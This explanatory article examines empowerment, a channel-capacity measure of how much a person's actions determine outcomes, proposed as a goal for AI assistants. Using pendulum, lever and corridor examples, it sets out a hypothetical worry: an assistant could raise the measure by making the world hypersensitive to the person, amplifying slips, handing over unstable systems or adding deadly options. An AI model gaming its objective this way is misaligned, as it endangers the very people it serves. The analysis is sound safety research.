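# Raising human empowerment by making the world hypersensitive to human actions

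## What empowerment measures, and why sensitivity can raise it

Empowerment is an information-theoretic measure of how much an agent's actions can determine what happens next. Researchers in artificial life and robotics introduced it in 2005 as a general-purpose drive for animals and robots. Some have since proposed it as a goal for machines that help people. A robot or AI system would act to keep its user's empowerment high, without having to know what the user wants. But the measure can go up when small differences in action lead to large differences in outcome. A system might therefore raise a person's empowerment by creating a hypersensitive world, in which everything around the person reacts strongly to whatever they do, including stumbles and idle gestures.

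### Bits, channels and rooms

Information theory measures, in bits, how much a received signal reveals about the signal sent. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers were equally likely. Identifying one of four equally likely things takes two such questions, so it gives 2 bits. Identifying one of N equally likely things gives log₂ N bits.

Suppose a person takes an action, A, and an observer sees only the state of the world afterwards, S. Mutual information is the amount that the observer learns, on average, about the action from the state:

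I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

Here H(S) is the uncertainty, in bits, about the outcome before the action is known, and H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains once it is known. More varied outcomes increase the total, and randomness reduces it.

Mutual information depends on habits, since a person who always does the same thing reveals nothing by doing it. Channel capacity strips the habits out by taking the best case. It is the largest mutual information that any way of choosing actions could produce:

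C = max over p(a) of I(A; S)

where p(a) stands for the probabilities with which the person picks each action. Empowerment is this capacity for one particular channel, the one that runs from a person's possible actions to the state of the world some fixed number of time steps later. That number of steps is the horizon.

In a deterministic world, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states a person can reach. *Empowerment*, an introduction to the field by Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), gives the argument. Every action has exactly one outcome, so knowing the action leaves no uncertainty and H(S | A) is zero. That leaves H(S), which is largest when all the reachable states are equally likely, and some choice of action probabilities will always make them so. A person in a corridor who must go through one of four doors, into four different rooms, has 2 bits of empowerment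 at a horizon of one move. A person in a locked room has one reachable state and log₂ 1 = 0 bits. If two of the four rooms look the same to whoever observes the result, only three states are distinguishable and empowerment falls to 1.58 bits. If a faulty lift takes people to one of the four rooms at random, whatever button they press, H(S) and H(S | A) are both 2 bits, so empowerment is zero.

*All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005) calculates empowerment for an agent on an endless grid that can step in four directions or stay put. In five steps the agent can reach 61 cells, which gives an empowerment of 5.93 bits. An immovable box obstructs the agent and lowers the figure to as little as 5.86 bits. A box that the agent can push, and whose position it can sense, raises the figure to as much as 7.79 bits, or about 221 combinations of final agent and box positions.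 The agent can still reach only 61 cells, but its empowerment rises because more of what it does leaves a trace.

Real actions and outcomes mostly vary continuously, so the number of distinguishable states would be infinite unless something limited how finely anyone could tell them apart. Modellers therefore add observation noise, which blurs the final state; *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) does so expressly to keep the capacity finite. If the noise stays fixed, making outcomes more sensitive to actions can raise empowerment. For example, suppose a dial turns through 100 degrees and moves a spot of light one centimetre along a wall per degree. If the person watching can distinguish two spots only when they are ten centimetres apart, the dial has roughly ten distinguishable results, or 3.3 bits. If the dial is regeared to move the spot ten centimetres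 per degree, it has roughly a hundred, or 6.6 bits, even though the person is no better at turning it. Each doubling of the sensitivity, which engineers also call the gain, adds one bit, provided that the hand is steady and the wall is long enough.

### A drive that needs no goal

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, at the University of Hertfordshire, introduced the measure in *Empowerment* (2005) for adaptive systems, without assistants in mind. Designers of such systems had to write a new utility function, a rule for which situations are better, for every task. Animals seem to manage with something more general. Evolution cannot have prepared them for each situation separately, because populations are small and a single wrong action can be fatal. The researchers therefore looked for a quantity that an organism could work out locally and that would guide it well most of the time.

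The idea of empowerment came from noticing that many specific goods increase what their holder can do next. Examples include sugar around a bacterium, rank in a group of chimpanzees and money in a bank account. The slogan was "everything else being equal, keep your options open." Players of the board game Othello had already found that the number of moves open to them was a good guide to the strength of a position. Counting moves is crude, though, since two moves may have the same effect and one move may have several. Channel capacity solves both problems. In the original version, the channel ends at the agent's own sensors, so influence that the agent cannot perceive does not count.

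Empowerment needs no special rule for death. A dead agent's actions all have the same effect, so its empowerment is zero, and it stays zero because death is an absorbing state (one with no way out). The definition also deliberately leaves out whether an action's effects are valuable. Klyubin and colleagues give the example of an animal in a dark place that can produce a flash visible to its own eyes. Selection for empowerment would preserve both the eyes and the flash, whether or not the flash is useful. Leaving out value lets one formula apply to bacteria, robots and people, but it also means that an agent's empowerment can rise without any benefit to the agent.

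*Keep Your Options Open* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2008) anticipates part of the objection. It grants that counterexamples are easy to construct. For example, a person might want a pole balanced on a cart to fall to the right, while a system maximising empowerment holds it upright. The paper replies that letting the pole fall is easy and raising it again is hard, so a highly empowered state is a good place to wait until a goal comes up. This is a good argument if the agent does not knock the pole over by accident.

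Empowerment measures what an agent could do, rather than what it does. The action probabilities that attain the maximum are used to score a situation, and *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) describes them as "not a model of what the human will do". For example, an empowerment-maximising agent may stand at the edge of a cliff because jumping is one more option, even if it never jumps.

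### From a robot's options to a person's

Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, describe how a robot might look after a person's empowerment. Isaac Asimov's fictional laws forbid a robot to harm people, then require it to obey them, then to protect itself. A robot cannot follow a rule about harm without understanding the word, and even lawyers disagree about what it covers. Salge and Polani wanted quantities that a robot could compute from a model of what actions do. The robot would maintain its own empowerment in place of the law on self-protection, and keep the person's empowerment high in place of the duty to protect people. For obedience they proposed transfer empowerment, the capacity from the person's actions to the robot's sensors. Keeping this capacity high keeps the robot where the person can affect it.

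Salge and Polani had reasons for thinking that people care about empowerment. The psychologist Martin Seligman had argued in the 1970s that people suffer when their actions have random effects or none. In a 2013 experiment by Trendafilov and Murray-Smith, people doing a control task associated low empowerment with frustration and performed better when empowerment was high. Salge and Polani also suggested that a core reason for building robots is to widen our options.

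Their scenarios are small and mostly reassuring. In one simulation, a laser beam bars a person's way but doesn't harm a robot. The person's empowerment is highest when the robot stands in the beam, so a robot that maximises it will block the laser, but only when the person is near enough to get past. Positions right next to the person score badly because the robot itself is an obstacle there. In a dungeon game from earlier work by Guckelsberger and Salge, a computer-controlled companion faces two enemies who are about to shoot. The companion is steered by a weighted sum of empowerment measures, with no programmed rule about rescuing. It first gets itself out of danger (the player has health to spare), then rescues the player, then deals with the remaining threat.

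In a third simulation, a robot copies the person's movements whenever it can see the person. Transfer empowerment is high wherever the line of sight is clear. Salge and Polani remark that the robot's response doesn't have to match the person's action, as long as it is consistent. The robot then amplifies what the person does, and the person can learn to use small movements as commands. They present this as an advantage, and it probably is one when the robot only copies the person's movements.

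Salge and Polani did not present their proposal as a complete ethics for robots. The robot has to recognise people and model what they can do and perceive, and the choice of which human sensors to model determines which kinds of influence it will protect. A robot with a short time horizon might stop a bullet or a fall into a pit but ignore damage that builds up over years. Other researchers have taken the idea further. *AvE* (2020) trained assistants on a fast approximation of the user's empowerment in a simulated remote-control task, and the forum post *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* extends the proposal to artificial general intelligence, AI with abilities as broad as a person's.

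### The worry

Suppose an AI system acts to raise the channel capacity from a person's possible actions to the state of the world at some later time. Any change that makes different actions lead to more distinguishable states then counts as a gain. The formula contains no term for whether the person intended the action, knew what it would cause, or survives it.

The corridor with four doors shows that empowerment doesn't depend on whether people know what an action will do, want the result or intend it. If the signs on the doors are swapped without anyone being told, empowerment is still 2 bits, because channel capacity assumes the sender knows which door leads where. Adding a fifth door that opens onto an empty lift shaft raises empowerment to log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits, because a dead body at the bottom of the shaft is a distinguishable state. Empowerment measured from the bottom is zero, so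 a system that follows the measure has a reason not to push anybody in, but it also has a reason to install the door. A person who leans on the wrong handle has made a slip, an executed action that differs from the intended one, and the result of a slip counts as much as any other in a plain count of reachable states.

Violent reactions to an agent's actions can raise its empowerment only if they are reproducible. If each footstep in a house set off a random explosion, the explosions would add nothing, because randomness is subtracted from the total. Empowerment also has a ceiling. On the grid, five steps with five possible actions each make 3,125 sequences, so no rearrangement of that world could give the agent more than 11.6 bits, about twice what it has on the empty grid. To reach the ceiling, every sequence would have to end in a different state, so stepping left and then right would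 have to lead somewhere different from stepping right and then left. Salge and colleagues describe an agent at this limit for another purpose. If its sensors recorded every action it had ever taken, its empowerment would be maximal everywhere and would no longer distinguish good places from bad ones. A hypersensitive world would reach the same limit through the real effects of the agent's actions instead of a record of them.

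An assistant could raise a person's empowerment by moving the person to a more sensitive state, such as next to the pushable box or at the edge of the cliff. This leaves the dynamics of the world unchanged, such states are limited in number, and the person can usually walk away from them. The assistant could instead change the dynamics so that every state is sensitive, which amounts to putting a pushable box beside every cell and regearing every dial, and the person would then have no calmer state to move to. Klyubin and colleagues already listed changes to the environment among the ways of altering empowerment, along with changes to sensors and actuators. A robot assistant can change the dynamics without building anything, because it is part of the person's environment and how it reacts is part of the dynamics. If it did something different and drastic for every twitch of its owner's hand,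 it would have the same effect as a regeared dial.

*Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* argues that nearly all technical objections to an AI that empowers people apply equally to an AI that empowers itself. Hypersensitivity looks like an exception. An agent that amplifies its own actions can use its own model to predict their effects, and it suffers the consequences of its mistakes, whereas an agent that amplifies a person's actions may have an excellent model that the person lacks. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) makes a related but wider complaint that the empowerment literature leaves out the limits of human reasoning and whether people attain their goals, which goal-based measures of power try to address.

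No known experiment has shown an assistant making a world hypersensitive to its user. The worry is an inference from the formula, from a proof that ties empowerment to sensitivity under certain assumptions, and from systems that partly resemble the feared one. In *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014), a simulated agent rearranged its surroundings to raise its own empowerment, not a user's. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) found that assistants can cause nearly the opposite harm. A bystander's actions had led to different futures, but once the assistant was at work they all led to the same outcome. Tests with people are even rarer. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), which proposes a different measure and tests it in a grid world, lists trials with human subjects in large, safety-critical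 settings as future work.

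## A pendulum balanced upright: the most empowered state is an unstable one

A rigid pendulum can rest hanging straight down, where a small push makes it swing a little and come back, or standing straight up, where a small push makes it fall. An agent that controls a weak motor at the pivot and aims only to maximise its own empowerment will swing the pendulum up and hold it in the unstable upright position. Researchers have obtained this result by several methods since 2008, and it is the clearest evidence that empowerment can favour instability.

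### Why the top scores higher

Take a pendulum one metre long with its whole mass at the tip. Near the top, gravity pulls it away from upright, and near the bottom gravity pulls it back. The same number sets the pace of both motions: λ = √(g/l), where g is the acceleration due to gravity and l is the length. Here λ is about 3.13 per second. If a kick at time zero gives the pendulum an angular velocity v, then at time t it has moved through an angle of

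upright: v × sinh(λt) / λ

hanging: v × sin(λt) / λ

A kick of one degree per second moves the upright pendulum by sinh(λt)/λ degrees, which is about 3.65 degrees after one second. The hyperbolic sine, sinh, soon grows exponentially. The same kick moves the hanging pendulum by sin(λt)/λ degrees. Because the ordinary sine stays between −1 and 1, this pendulum never gets more than 1/λ, or about 0.32 degrees, from where it started, and after one second it is almost exactly back there. Without gravity, the kick would move either pendulum by one degree in a second.

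So the upright pendulum moves more than eleven times as far as the hanging one ever does. As with the regeared dial, each doubling adds one bit, so the upright pendulum gains about 3.5 bits if the kicks are large compared with the observation noise. The formulas hold only for small angles, and the advantage can't keep growing because a pendulum has only one circle to move around.

### From small pushes to bits

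Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues (2024), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems*, derived the link between empowerment and sensitivity for a much wider class of systems. They start from a state x, which for the pendulum consists of its angle and its angular velocity. The state changes for three reasons:

dx = f(x) dt + g(x) da + dη

The first term is what the system does by itself, the second is the effect of the agent's action a, and the third is random disturbance. The derivation assumes that actions and disturbances are both small, so one can first calculate the path the system would follow without them, and then how far each small action would shift it from that path.

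An action shifts the next state by an amount that g determines. At every later step, a matrix called the Jacobian converts a small difference in the current state into a difference in the following one. Multiplying these matrices gives the sensitivity of any later state to any earlier action. The shift grows with each multiplication along the path of an upright pendulum, but goes back and forth along the path of a hanging one.

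Tiomkin and colleagues collect all these sensitivities in one large matrix, F, with a row for each component of the later states and a column for each earlier action. The whole system then reduces to

δx = F δa + noise

where δa is the sequence of small actions and δx is the resulting shift in the states. The equation is linear only in the shifts. The undisturbed path can be as curved as it likes, and F differs from one starting state to another, so some states come out as more empowered than others.

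An equation of this form describes a Gaussian channel, a link that scales and mixes its input numbers and adds noise with a bell-shaped distribution. Telecommunications engineers have long known how to calculate the capacity of such a link. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2012) had already used this method for sequences of three or four actions in *Approximation of Empowerment in the Continuous Domain*. Without a limit on the size of the actions, the capacity would be infinite even with observation noise. The model therefore caps the total variance of the actions at P, called the power budget, though it isn't power in the physical sense.

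The next step is a singular value decomposition, a standard way of splitting a matrix into independent channels. Each channel links one pattern of actions to one pattern of outcomes and multiplies the signal by a fixed factor, its singular value sᵢ. If the noise in every channel has a variance of one, the capacity is

C = max of Σ ½ ln(1 + Gᵢ pᵢ), with Σ pᵢ = P

where pᵢ is the share of the power budget that goes to channel i and Gᵢ is that channel's gain in power. The natural logarithm gives the result in units called nats, and dividing by 0.693 converts them to bits.

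Both papers print the singular value sᵢ in place of Gᵢ, but the algebra requires its square, so Gᵢ here means sᵢ². In the equation that Salge and colleagues give just before their formula, the singular values multiply the signal, and multiplying a signal by sᵢ multiplies its variance by sᵢ². With the square, doubling the sensitivity adds one bit once the signal is well above the noise, as it did for the dial. Without the square, it would add half a bit. The choice can sometimes change which of two states scores higher, but only if at least one of them has several channels.

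A procedure called water-filling divides the budget among the channels. It works like pouring an amount P of water into a tank whose floor has one step per channel, at height 1/Gᵢ. The water covers the lowest steps first, and its depth over each step is that channel's share. If two channels have gains of 4 and 1, their steps are at heights 0.25 and 1. A budget of 0.5 goes entirely to the stronger channel. A budget of 2 raises the water to 1.625, which gives the stronger channel 1.375 and the weaker one 0.625, for a capacity of 1.18 nats, or 1.70 bits.

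A weak agent's empowerment therefore depends almost entirely on the largest amplification available to it. When Salge and colleagues raised the power budget in their pendulum simulation, a new ridge of high empowerment appeared around the hanging position, and the agent left the pendulum there. This happened at roughly the point where the motor became strong enough to move the pendulum anywhere without first swinging it back and forth. They suspected a connection but did not prove one. If they are right, agents prefer the unstable position only when they are weak compared with the forces around them.

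Empowerment depends on time as well as strength. An upright pendulum's sensitivity to an early push grows roughly as e^(λt), so each additional second of horizon adds about λ/0.693, or 4.5, bits while the angles stay small. A hanging pendulum has no comparable gain from a longer horizon.

The growth rate λ is a Lyapunov exponent, the rate at which two nearly identical states of a system move apart. At 3.13 per second, a small difference doubles about every 0.22 seconds. Ordinary Lyapunov exponents measure divergence in every direction, whatever causes it. Tiomkin and colleagues define a controlled version that follows the effect of a single action far into the future and measures only the divergence that the action can start. The two versions agree if the agent can push the state in every direction. But if two pendulums stand upright side by side and the agent has a motor on only one, the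 ordinary exponents reflect the instability of both, while the controlled exponents reflect only that of the pendulum with the motor. A system can therefore be highly unstable without giving an agent any empowerment, which matters for steering chaotic systems such as the weather.

The derivation shows that, for small actions and a fixed amount of noise, empowerment increases with the system's sensitivity to the agent. Only the noise added at the end, in observing the result, stays fixed as the signal grows. Motor noise (random error in the agent's movements) and disturbances that enter along the way pass through the same Jacobians as the actions and grow with them.

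### What the controllers did

Tiomkin and colleagues tested the theory on a simulated pendulum, 1 m long with a mass of 1 kg, driven by a motor with a maximum torque of 1 newton metre. Holding this pendulum horizontal takes 9.8 newton metres, and a steady push at full torque would hold it only about 6 degrees from hanging straight down. The controller could therefore raise it only by pushing it back and forth to build up energy. The program contained no reward for being upright. At each moment, the controller calculated the empowerment, over a half-second horizon, of the state each available torque would lead to, and applied the torque that gave the highest value.

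The controller used full torque at first and brought the pendulum upright after about 13 seconds, then needed only very small torques to keep it there. A second version maximised the controlled Lyapunov exponent, and a third maximised the influence of a single initial kick on the entire path that followed. Both brought the pendulum upright in about 10 seconds. In all three cases, the pattern of scores resembled the one engineers get by designing a reward specifically for this task.

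The differences in empowerment that guide such a controller can be small. Over half a second, a kick of one degree per second moves the upright pendulum by 0.73 degrees and the hanging one by 0.32, a much narrower gap than after a full second. In one simulation by Salge and colleagues, empowerment was 0.33 bits in the pendulum's best state and 0.20 bits in its worst.

Tiomkin and colleagues also tried two harder systems. The first was a double pendulum, which has two links and can move chaotically. The motor acted only at the joint between the links, so the controller couldn't push the system in every direction, and it was not obvious that the controller could balance the pendulum even if the pendulum reached the top. The pendulum ended with both links upright. The second system was a cart-pole, a pole on a cart that runs along a rail. The controller could push only the cart, which weighed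 ten times as much as the pole, but it still raised the pole and balanced it.

These results don't depend on treating the effects of actions as linear. In *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, Jung, Polani and Stone (2011) estimated empowerment by sampling the outcomes of all 125 possible three-action sequences for the pendulum. Their controller swung the pendulum up and balanced it for the rest of a 20-second run. It behaved in nearly the same way as the best possible controller they calculated for the explicit goal of getting the pendulum up quickly and keeping it there.

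Jung and colleagues also tested the controller on a simulated bicycle. They counted the bicycle as fallen once it leaned by more than 12 degrees, and made this an absorbing state, which no action can leave. The controller kept the bicycle up for 20 seconds from a wide range of starting positions, and many of the failures began from positions from which no rider could have recovered. The controller avoids falling because a fallen bicycle has no empowerment at all, whereas a hanging pendulum still responds to the motor, though less than an upright one.

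Their third system was the acrobot, a jointed figure that hangs from a bar like a gymnast and can apply force only at the hips. It swung up into a handstand and stayed there. Full force in one direction or the other was too crude for balancing, so the designers supplied the ability to balance as a ready-made action, taken from a conventional controller and useful only very close to the handstand. Maximizing empowerment led the acrobot to swing up to this unstable position and select the balance action once it got there.

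In these tests the controller was given the equations of motion. When Jung and colleagues had it learn them from experience instead, it settled into balancing the pendulum after three practice episodes. R-MAX, a standard learning algorithm that was given the goal, needed between 23 and 165 episodes, depending on how finely it divided the possible states. It eventually did somewhat better at that goal.

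Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization*, trained neural networks to estimate the sensitivity matrix from samples of a system's behaviour. They calculated capacity with the same formula as the other two papers, again printed with the singular value unsquared. Their controller learned to swing up a pendulum using only 64-by-64-pixel images of it. On the cart-pole, it eventually did about as well as controllers rewarded directly for keeping the pole up. It also kept a simulated one-legged robot standing through a 200-step test, while random actions made it fall over.

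Zhao and colleagues conclude that "the higher its empowerment value, the safer the agent is," which is nearly the opposite of the worry about hypersensitive worlds. They argue that an agent with many reachable futures can act to avoid the bad ones. In their example, a ball can reach its goal through a short, narrow tunnel or a longer, wider one. Empowerment is lower in the narrow tunnel because the walls block more of the ball's movements, and adding empowerment to the reward affected how cautiously the ball chose a route. The argument works well for tunnels, but an upright pendulum has high empowerment for a different reason than an open room does. Nothing obstructs an agent in the room, and it can undo a wrong step by stepping back. When the pendulum is upright, gravity amplifies whatever the agent does, so a push in the wrong direction soon becomes impossible to undo.

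### When someone else has to hold it up

In all these experiments, the controller that sought out the unstable position also stabilised it. It had an exact or well-learned model of the system and reacted quickly; Salge and colleagues' controller chose a new action a hundred times per simulated second. Nothing fell over, so the pendulum gives no direct evidence that maximising empowerment is dangerous. But these experiments don't test whether the system would stay stable if an assistant created the instability and a person had to manage it.

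How the controllers calculate empowerment is a reason for doubt. Tiomkin, Salge and Polani (2025), in *Process empowerment for robust intrinsic motivation*, explain that the usual measure is open-loop, meaning it scores action sequences that the agent fixes in advance and would carry out whatever happened along the way. A controller uses these sequences only to score states, and after moving to the best state it reacts to events as they happen. The upright pendulum's high score is therefore calculated as if nobody would react to catch it when it starts to fall. This does no harm when the agent that could push the pendulum also catches it.

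Suppose an assistant raises the pendulum and gives a person control of the 1-newton-metre motor. If the pendulum starts at rest, one degree from upright, the person has about 0.56 seconds to respond. By then it is only 3 degrees from upright, but it is falling too fast for the motor to stop it. If the assistant instead places it a tenth of a degree from upright, the person gains only another 0.74 seconds. Having so little time to respond doesn't lower the person's empowerment, just as swapping the signs on the doors didn't.

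The 2025 paper proposes replacing the open-loop measure with process empowerment, which scores ways of reacting instead of fixed sequences of actions. The new measure was more robust in small simulated worlds with disturbances, including a bridge in the wind. The work covers only worlds with discrete states and leaves full interaction between several agents for later. Process empowerment might help with the handover, since the person has to react in time. But it is still a capacity, a maximum over all the ways of reacting that the model allows. An assistant that modeled a person as able to react a hundred times a second would still overestimate the person's empowerment when the pendulum is upright.

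If the assistant keeps balancing the pendulum after the handover and corrects every deviation, it also corrects the ones the person makes on purpose. A kick that would have moved a free pendulum by 3.65 degrees then barely moves it, and the person's empowerment over the pendulum falls towards zero. An assistant that maximises the person's empowerment, and includes its own behaviour in its model of the world, therefore has a reason to bring the pendulum up and then stop correcting the person. Ideally it would cancel gusts of wind and let the person's pushes through, though this would let accidental pushes through too.

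An assistant with a strong motor could offer a more comfortable arrangement, in which the person turns a dial to any angle and the assistant moves the pendulum there and holds it. The person would then have many distinguishable outcomes to choose from, and after a mistake the pendulum would stay where it was until the person turned the dial back. So high empowerment doesn't require instability. Whether an assistant would choose this arrangement depends on the horizon and on what else it can change. With the dial, the person can choose among the same number of angles after ten seconds as after one, while an unstable system gains bits every second until it reaches its limits. The measure counts bits from both arrangements equally, though only the dial lets the person correct a mistake at leisure.

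An assistant that looks ahead to the person's later empowerment also has some reason to keep the pendulum upright, or at least to raise it again after a fall, because a hanging pendulum offers less empowerment than an upright one. This reason depends on the pendulum being less sensitive when it hangs. If the assistant could alter the dynamics so that the pendulum was equally sensitive in every position, a fall would not reduce the person's empowerment, and the assistant would no longer have this reason to prevent it.

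Tiomkin and colleagues ask whether maximising empowerment could itself make a system unstable. They do not expect runaway results, because the agents in question usually have limited power, but they leave to future work both the formal analysis and the question of what happens when one agent affects another's empowerment. Limited power is a good safeguard for an agent on its own, which has to reach a sensitive state by its own weak efforts and can't change how sensitive the state is. It is less effective when a person has an assistant, because capacity depends on gain multiplied by power, and the assistant can raise the gain without changing the person's power. A weak agent's empowerment depends mostly on its single largest gain, so the person with the least power of their own would get the largest share of their score from whatever the assistant had made most sensitive.

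## A lever in an unsteady hand: what amplification does to slips

An assistant can raise a weak person's empowerment by making the world respond more strongly to whatever the person controls. But people make slips, and amplification enlarges the effects of slips as well as those of deliberate actions. How much amplification helps depends on where the errors enter.

Imagine a person who slides a heavy load along a floor by pushing a lever. An assistant sets the gain, g, which is the number of units the load moves for each unit of push. The example is invented, and its figures are plain calculations, not experimental results. The load stops at

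outcome = g × (intended push + motor noise) + observation noise

Motor noise, here the tremor in the person's hand, enters before the amplifier. Observation noise, the blur in reading off where the load has stopped, enters afterwards. If both kinds of noise have bell-shaped distributions, the Gaussian-channel formula used for the pendulum gives the person's empowerment:

C = ½ log₂(1 + g²P / (g²M + N))

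Here P is the largest variance the intended pushes may have, M is the variance of the motor noise and N is the variance of the observation noise. The squared gain multiplies P and M but not N, because only the push and the motor noise pass through the amplifier.

### Turning up the gain

Suppose P = 1, M = 0.01 and N = 1. A typical push is then one unit long, tremor typically adds or subtracts a tenth of a unit, and an observer can locate the load only to within about one unit. A glass partition stands five units away on each side of the load.

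| Gain | Empowerment (bits) | Empowerment with a perfectly steady hand (bits) | Typical scatter from tremor (units) | Chance of hitting the glass while trying to hold the lever still |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.1 | practically zero |
| 10 | 2.84 | 3.33 | 1 | less than one in a million |
| 100 | 3.32 | 6.64 | 10 | 62% |
| 1,000 | 3.33 | 9.97 | 100 | 96% |

Raising the gain from 1 to 10 is worthwhile because it adds 2.34 bits and the glass stays safe. Raising it from 10 to 100 adds only 0.49 bits and makes the lever unusable near glass. At a gain of 10 the amplified tremor is as large as the blur, so further amplification can add at most half a bit. Empowerment levels off at ½ log₂(1 + P/M), or 3.33 bits, which is about ten distinguishable pushes.

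But empowerment never falls as gain increases, so an assistant that faces no penalty for extra gain always has some reason, however slight, to add more. The formula contains no term for the scatter or the glass. If the assistant's model leaves out the tremor, the reason is no longer slight, because every tenfold increase in gain appears to add about 3.3 bits, without limit.

A designer could easily make the mistake of treating a hand's tremor as if it entered after the amplifier. The introduction to empowerment by Salge and colleagues models the channel as S = TA + Z, where T is the amplification and Z combines the errors of acting and sensing. In the simplest version, Z has the same size in every state, so if the tremor is included in Z, amplification drowns it out. Their more general version lets the noise vary from state to state, and a designer who remeasured it at each level of amplification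 would get the right answer.

The lever also shows why Tiomkin and colleagues had to include observation noise to compare different states of their pendulum. If N is zero, g² cancels out of the formula and empowerment is 3.33 bits at every gain. Sensitivity raises empowerment only because the outcome is observed, or modeled as observed, with noise.

Making the blur ten times finer raises C exactly as much as raising the gain tenfold, which suggests a safer way to get the same bits. With a good pair of binoculars, the person could leave the gain at 1 and still have 2.84 bits, while tremor would move the load by only a tenth of a unit. If an assistant scores the channel as far as the person's own senses, as in the original definition of empowerment, handing over the binoculars raises the score. If it scores the state of the world with a blur that the modeller has fixed in advance, the binoculars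 don't change the score, and the assistant can only adjust the lever.

Capacity is also calculated as if the person will use the whole amplified range. At a gain of 100, a typical push sends the load 100 units away. Someone who still wants to place it within a unit or so of where it is now needs pushes of about 0.01, a tenth the size of the tremor. For this person, the outcome carries 0.50 bits of information about the intention at a gain of 1, 0.29 bits at a gain of 10 and 0.007 bits at a gain of 100. Raising the gain from 1 to 100 therefore removes nearly all their control over the task they were doing, even though their empowerment rises more than sixfold.

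Engineers who need precision scale movements down instead. *Soft Fibrous Syringe Architecture for Electricity‐Free and Motorless Control* describes a robotic catheter with an adjustable ratio between the surgeon's hand movement and the tip's movement. In a test of tracing a circle with a 5 mm radius, the robot's typical error was less than a third of that of a needle moved directly by hand. On the imaginary lever, lowering the gain from 1 to 0.3 would cut empowerment from 0.50 bits to 0.06. Surgeons can work at low gain because they can magnify what they see, which makes up for the loss.

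### What no amplifier can add

The ceiling of 3.33 bits follows from a standard theorem called the data-processing inequality. Suppose that X affects Y, that Y affects Z, and that X has no other way of affecting Z. Then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

Z can't reveal more about X than Y does. Anyone who knows Y could simulate Z by adding the same kind of randomness as the second step, so they learn nothing more about X from seeing the real Z. Similarly, enlarging a photocopy can't restore a word that was lost in the copying.

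In the lever example, X is the push the person intends, Y is the push the hand delivers and Z is where the load stops. Tremor adds noise to the push before the lever amplifies it. Amplification can protect the remaining information about X from the noise at the load, which is why the first tenfold increase helped so much, but it can't add any information about X.

The theorem makes hypersensitive worlds less of a worry when an assistant measures empowerment from a person's intentions and has a correct model of the person's hands, because making the world more sensitive then soon stops raising measured empowerment. Both conditions matter. A robot's action is the command its program issues, and its motors add errors afterwards, so the channel already starts before the errors. But a sensor on a lever records a person's push after tremor has affected it. If the assistant treats this recording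 as the action, it counts the tremor as part of the signal, and measured empowerment at a gain of 100 is 6.65 bits instead of 3.32. The theorem still holds, but for a channel that starts with the hand rather than the person's intention.

The theorem also assumes that the movement is the amplifier's only input. An assistant with a second source of information can do better than an amplifier, as a spelling checker does when it uses the rest of the sentence to infer which key a typist meant to press. Halving the tremor would raise the lever's empowerment by about one bit at a gain of 100, but by only 0.003 bits at a gain of 1. So an assistant that has already made the world very sensitive, and knows about the tremor, can increase empowerment more by steadying the person's hand than by amplifying further. This benefits the person, though it would be better still if the assistant steadied the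 hand first and then left the gain alone.

### How steady people are

Researchers have been measuring the human end of this channel for more than seventy years. In 1952, as *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking* recounts, William Hick found that people's reaction times grew in proportion to the logarithm of the number of options they had to choose between. Paul Fitts then did something similar for movement. Fitts's law, in the version now common, gives the time a person needs to reach a target of width W at a distance D:

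time = a + b × log₂(1 + D/W)

The constants a and b have to come from experiment. The logarithm is the difficulty of the movement in bits. Touching a button one centimetre wide from 15 centimetres away is a 4-bit movement, and halving the button's width raises the difficulty to nearly 5 bits. Dividing the difficulty by the time taken gives a rate in bits per second, called throughput.

Fitts drew only a loose analogy with information theory. Gori and Rioul (2018), in *A Kinematic Information-Theoretic Transmission Scheme for Goal-Directed Movements*, made it precise using recordings from two earlier experiments, in which 28 people moved a cursor with a stylus or a mouse. They found that a reach has two phases. In the first 0.2 to 0.35 seconds, the hand covers about 70 per cent of the distance, and its position varies more and more from one attempt to the next. Then the person corrects the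 movement by eye and feel, and the variation shrinks towards zero. In the mouse recordings, the variation peaked at about 8 per cent of the distance to the target.

The lever's invented tremor of 10 per cent of a typical push is therefore fairly realistic. The 8 per cent figure is rough, because distance explained only about a quarter of the variation in scatter, and real scatter grows with the length of the movement while the lever's stays fixed. If the lever's tremor were 8 per cent, its ceiling would be 3.67 bits.

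Gori and Rioul model each correction in the second phase as one use of a noisy channel from brain to limb, with a capacity of ½ log₂(1 + P/N). Their N is the noise of the motor system, so this is the same expression as the lever's ceiling. They prove that n corrections can't carry more than n times this capacity, and that each ideal correction would divide the remaining variance by 1 + P/N. People hit small targets by making several corrections. Movements lasted about a second on average, and correction took up at least two-thirds of that time. If a world reacts irreversibly to the opening sweep of the hand, people are left with something like the 8 per cent error, because they never reach the phase in which they would have corrected it.

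Researchers can also increase the noise in the laboratory. Dunlop and MacKenzie (2026), in *Modelling and Correcting the Effects of Tremor on Touchscreen Interaction*, gave 24 volunteers an electrical glove that made the hand holding a smartphone shake four times a second while they tapped targets on its screen with the other hand. Compared with no current, the strongest current raised the share of targets missed from 3.9 to 19.2 per cent and reduced throughput from 5.43 to 3.83 bits per second. The experiment measured both the scatter of the taps, which corresponds to M, and the rate of misses.

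The study also gives a real example of the second source of information. The phone's motion sensors detect the shaking, and software trained on their readings made the taps significantly more accurate. Dunlop and MacKenzie cite an earlier system by Plaumann and colleagues that added a sensor worn on the finger and cut misses by up to 40 per cent under moderate tremor.

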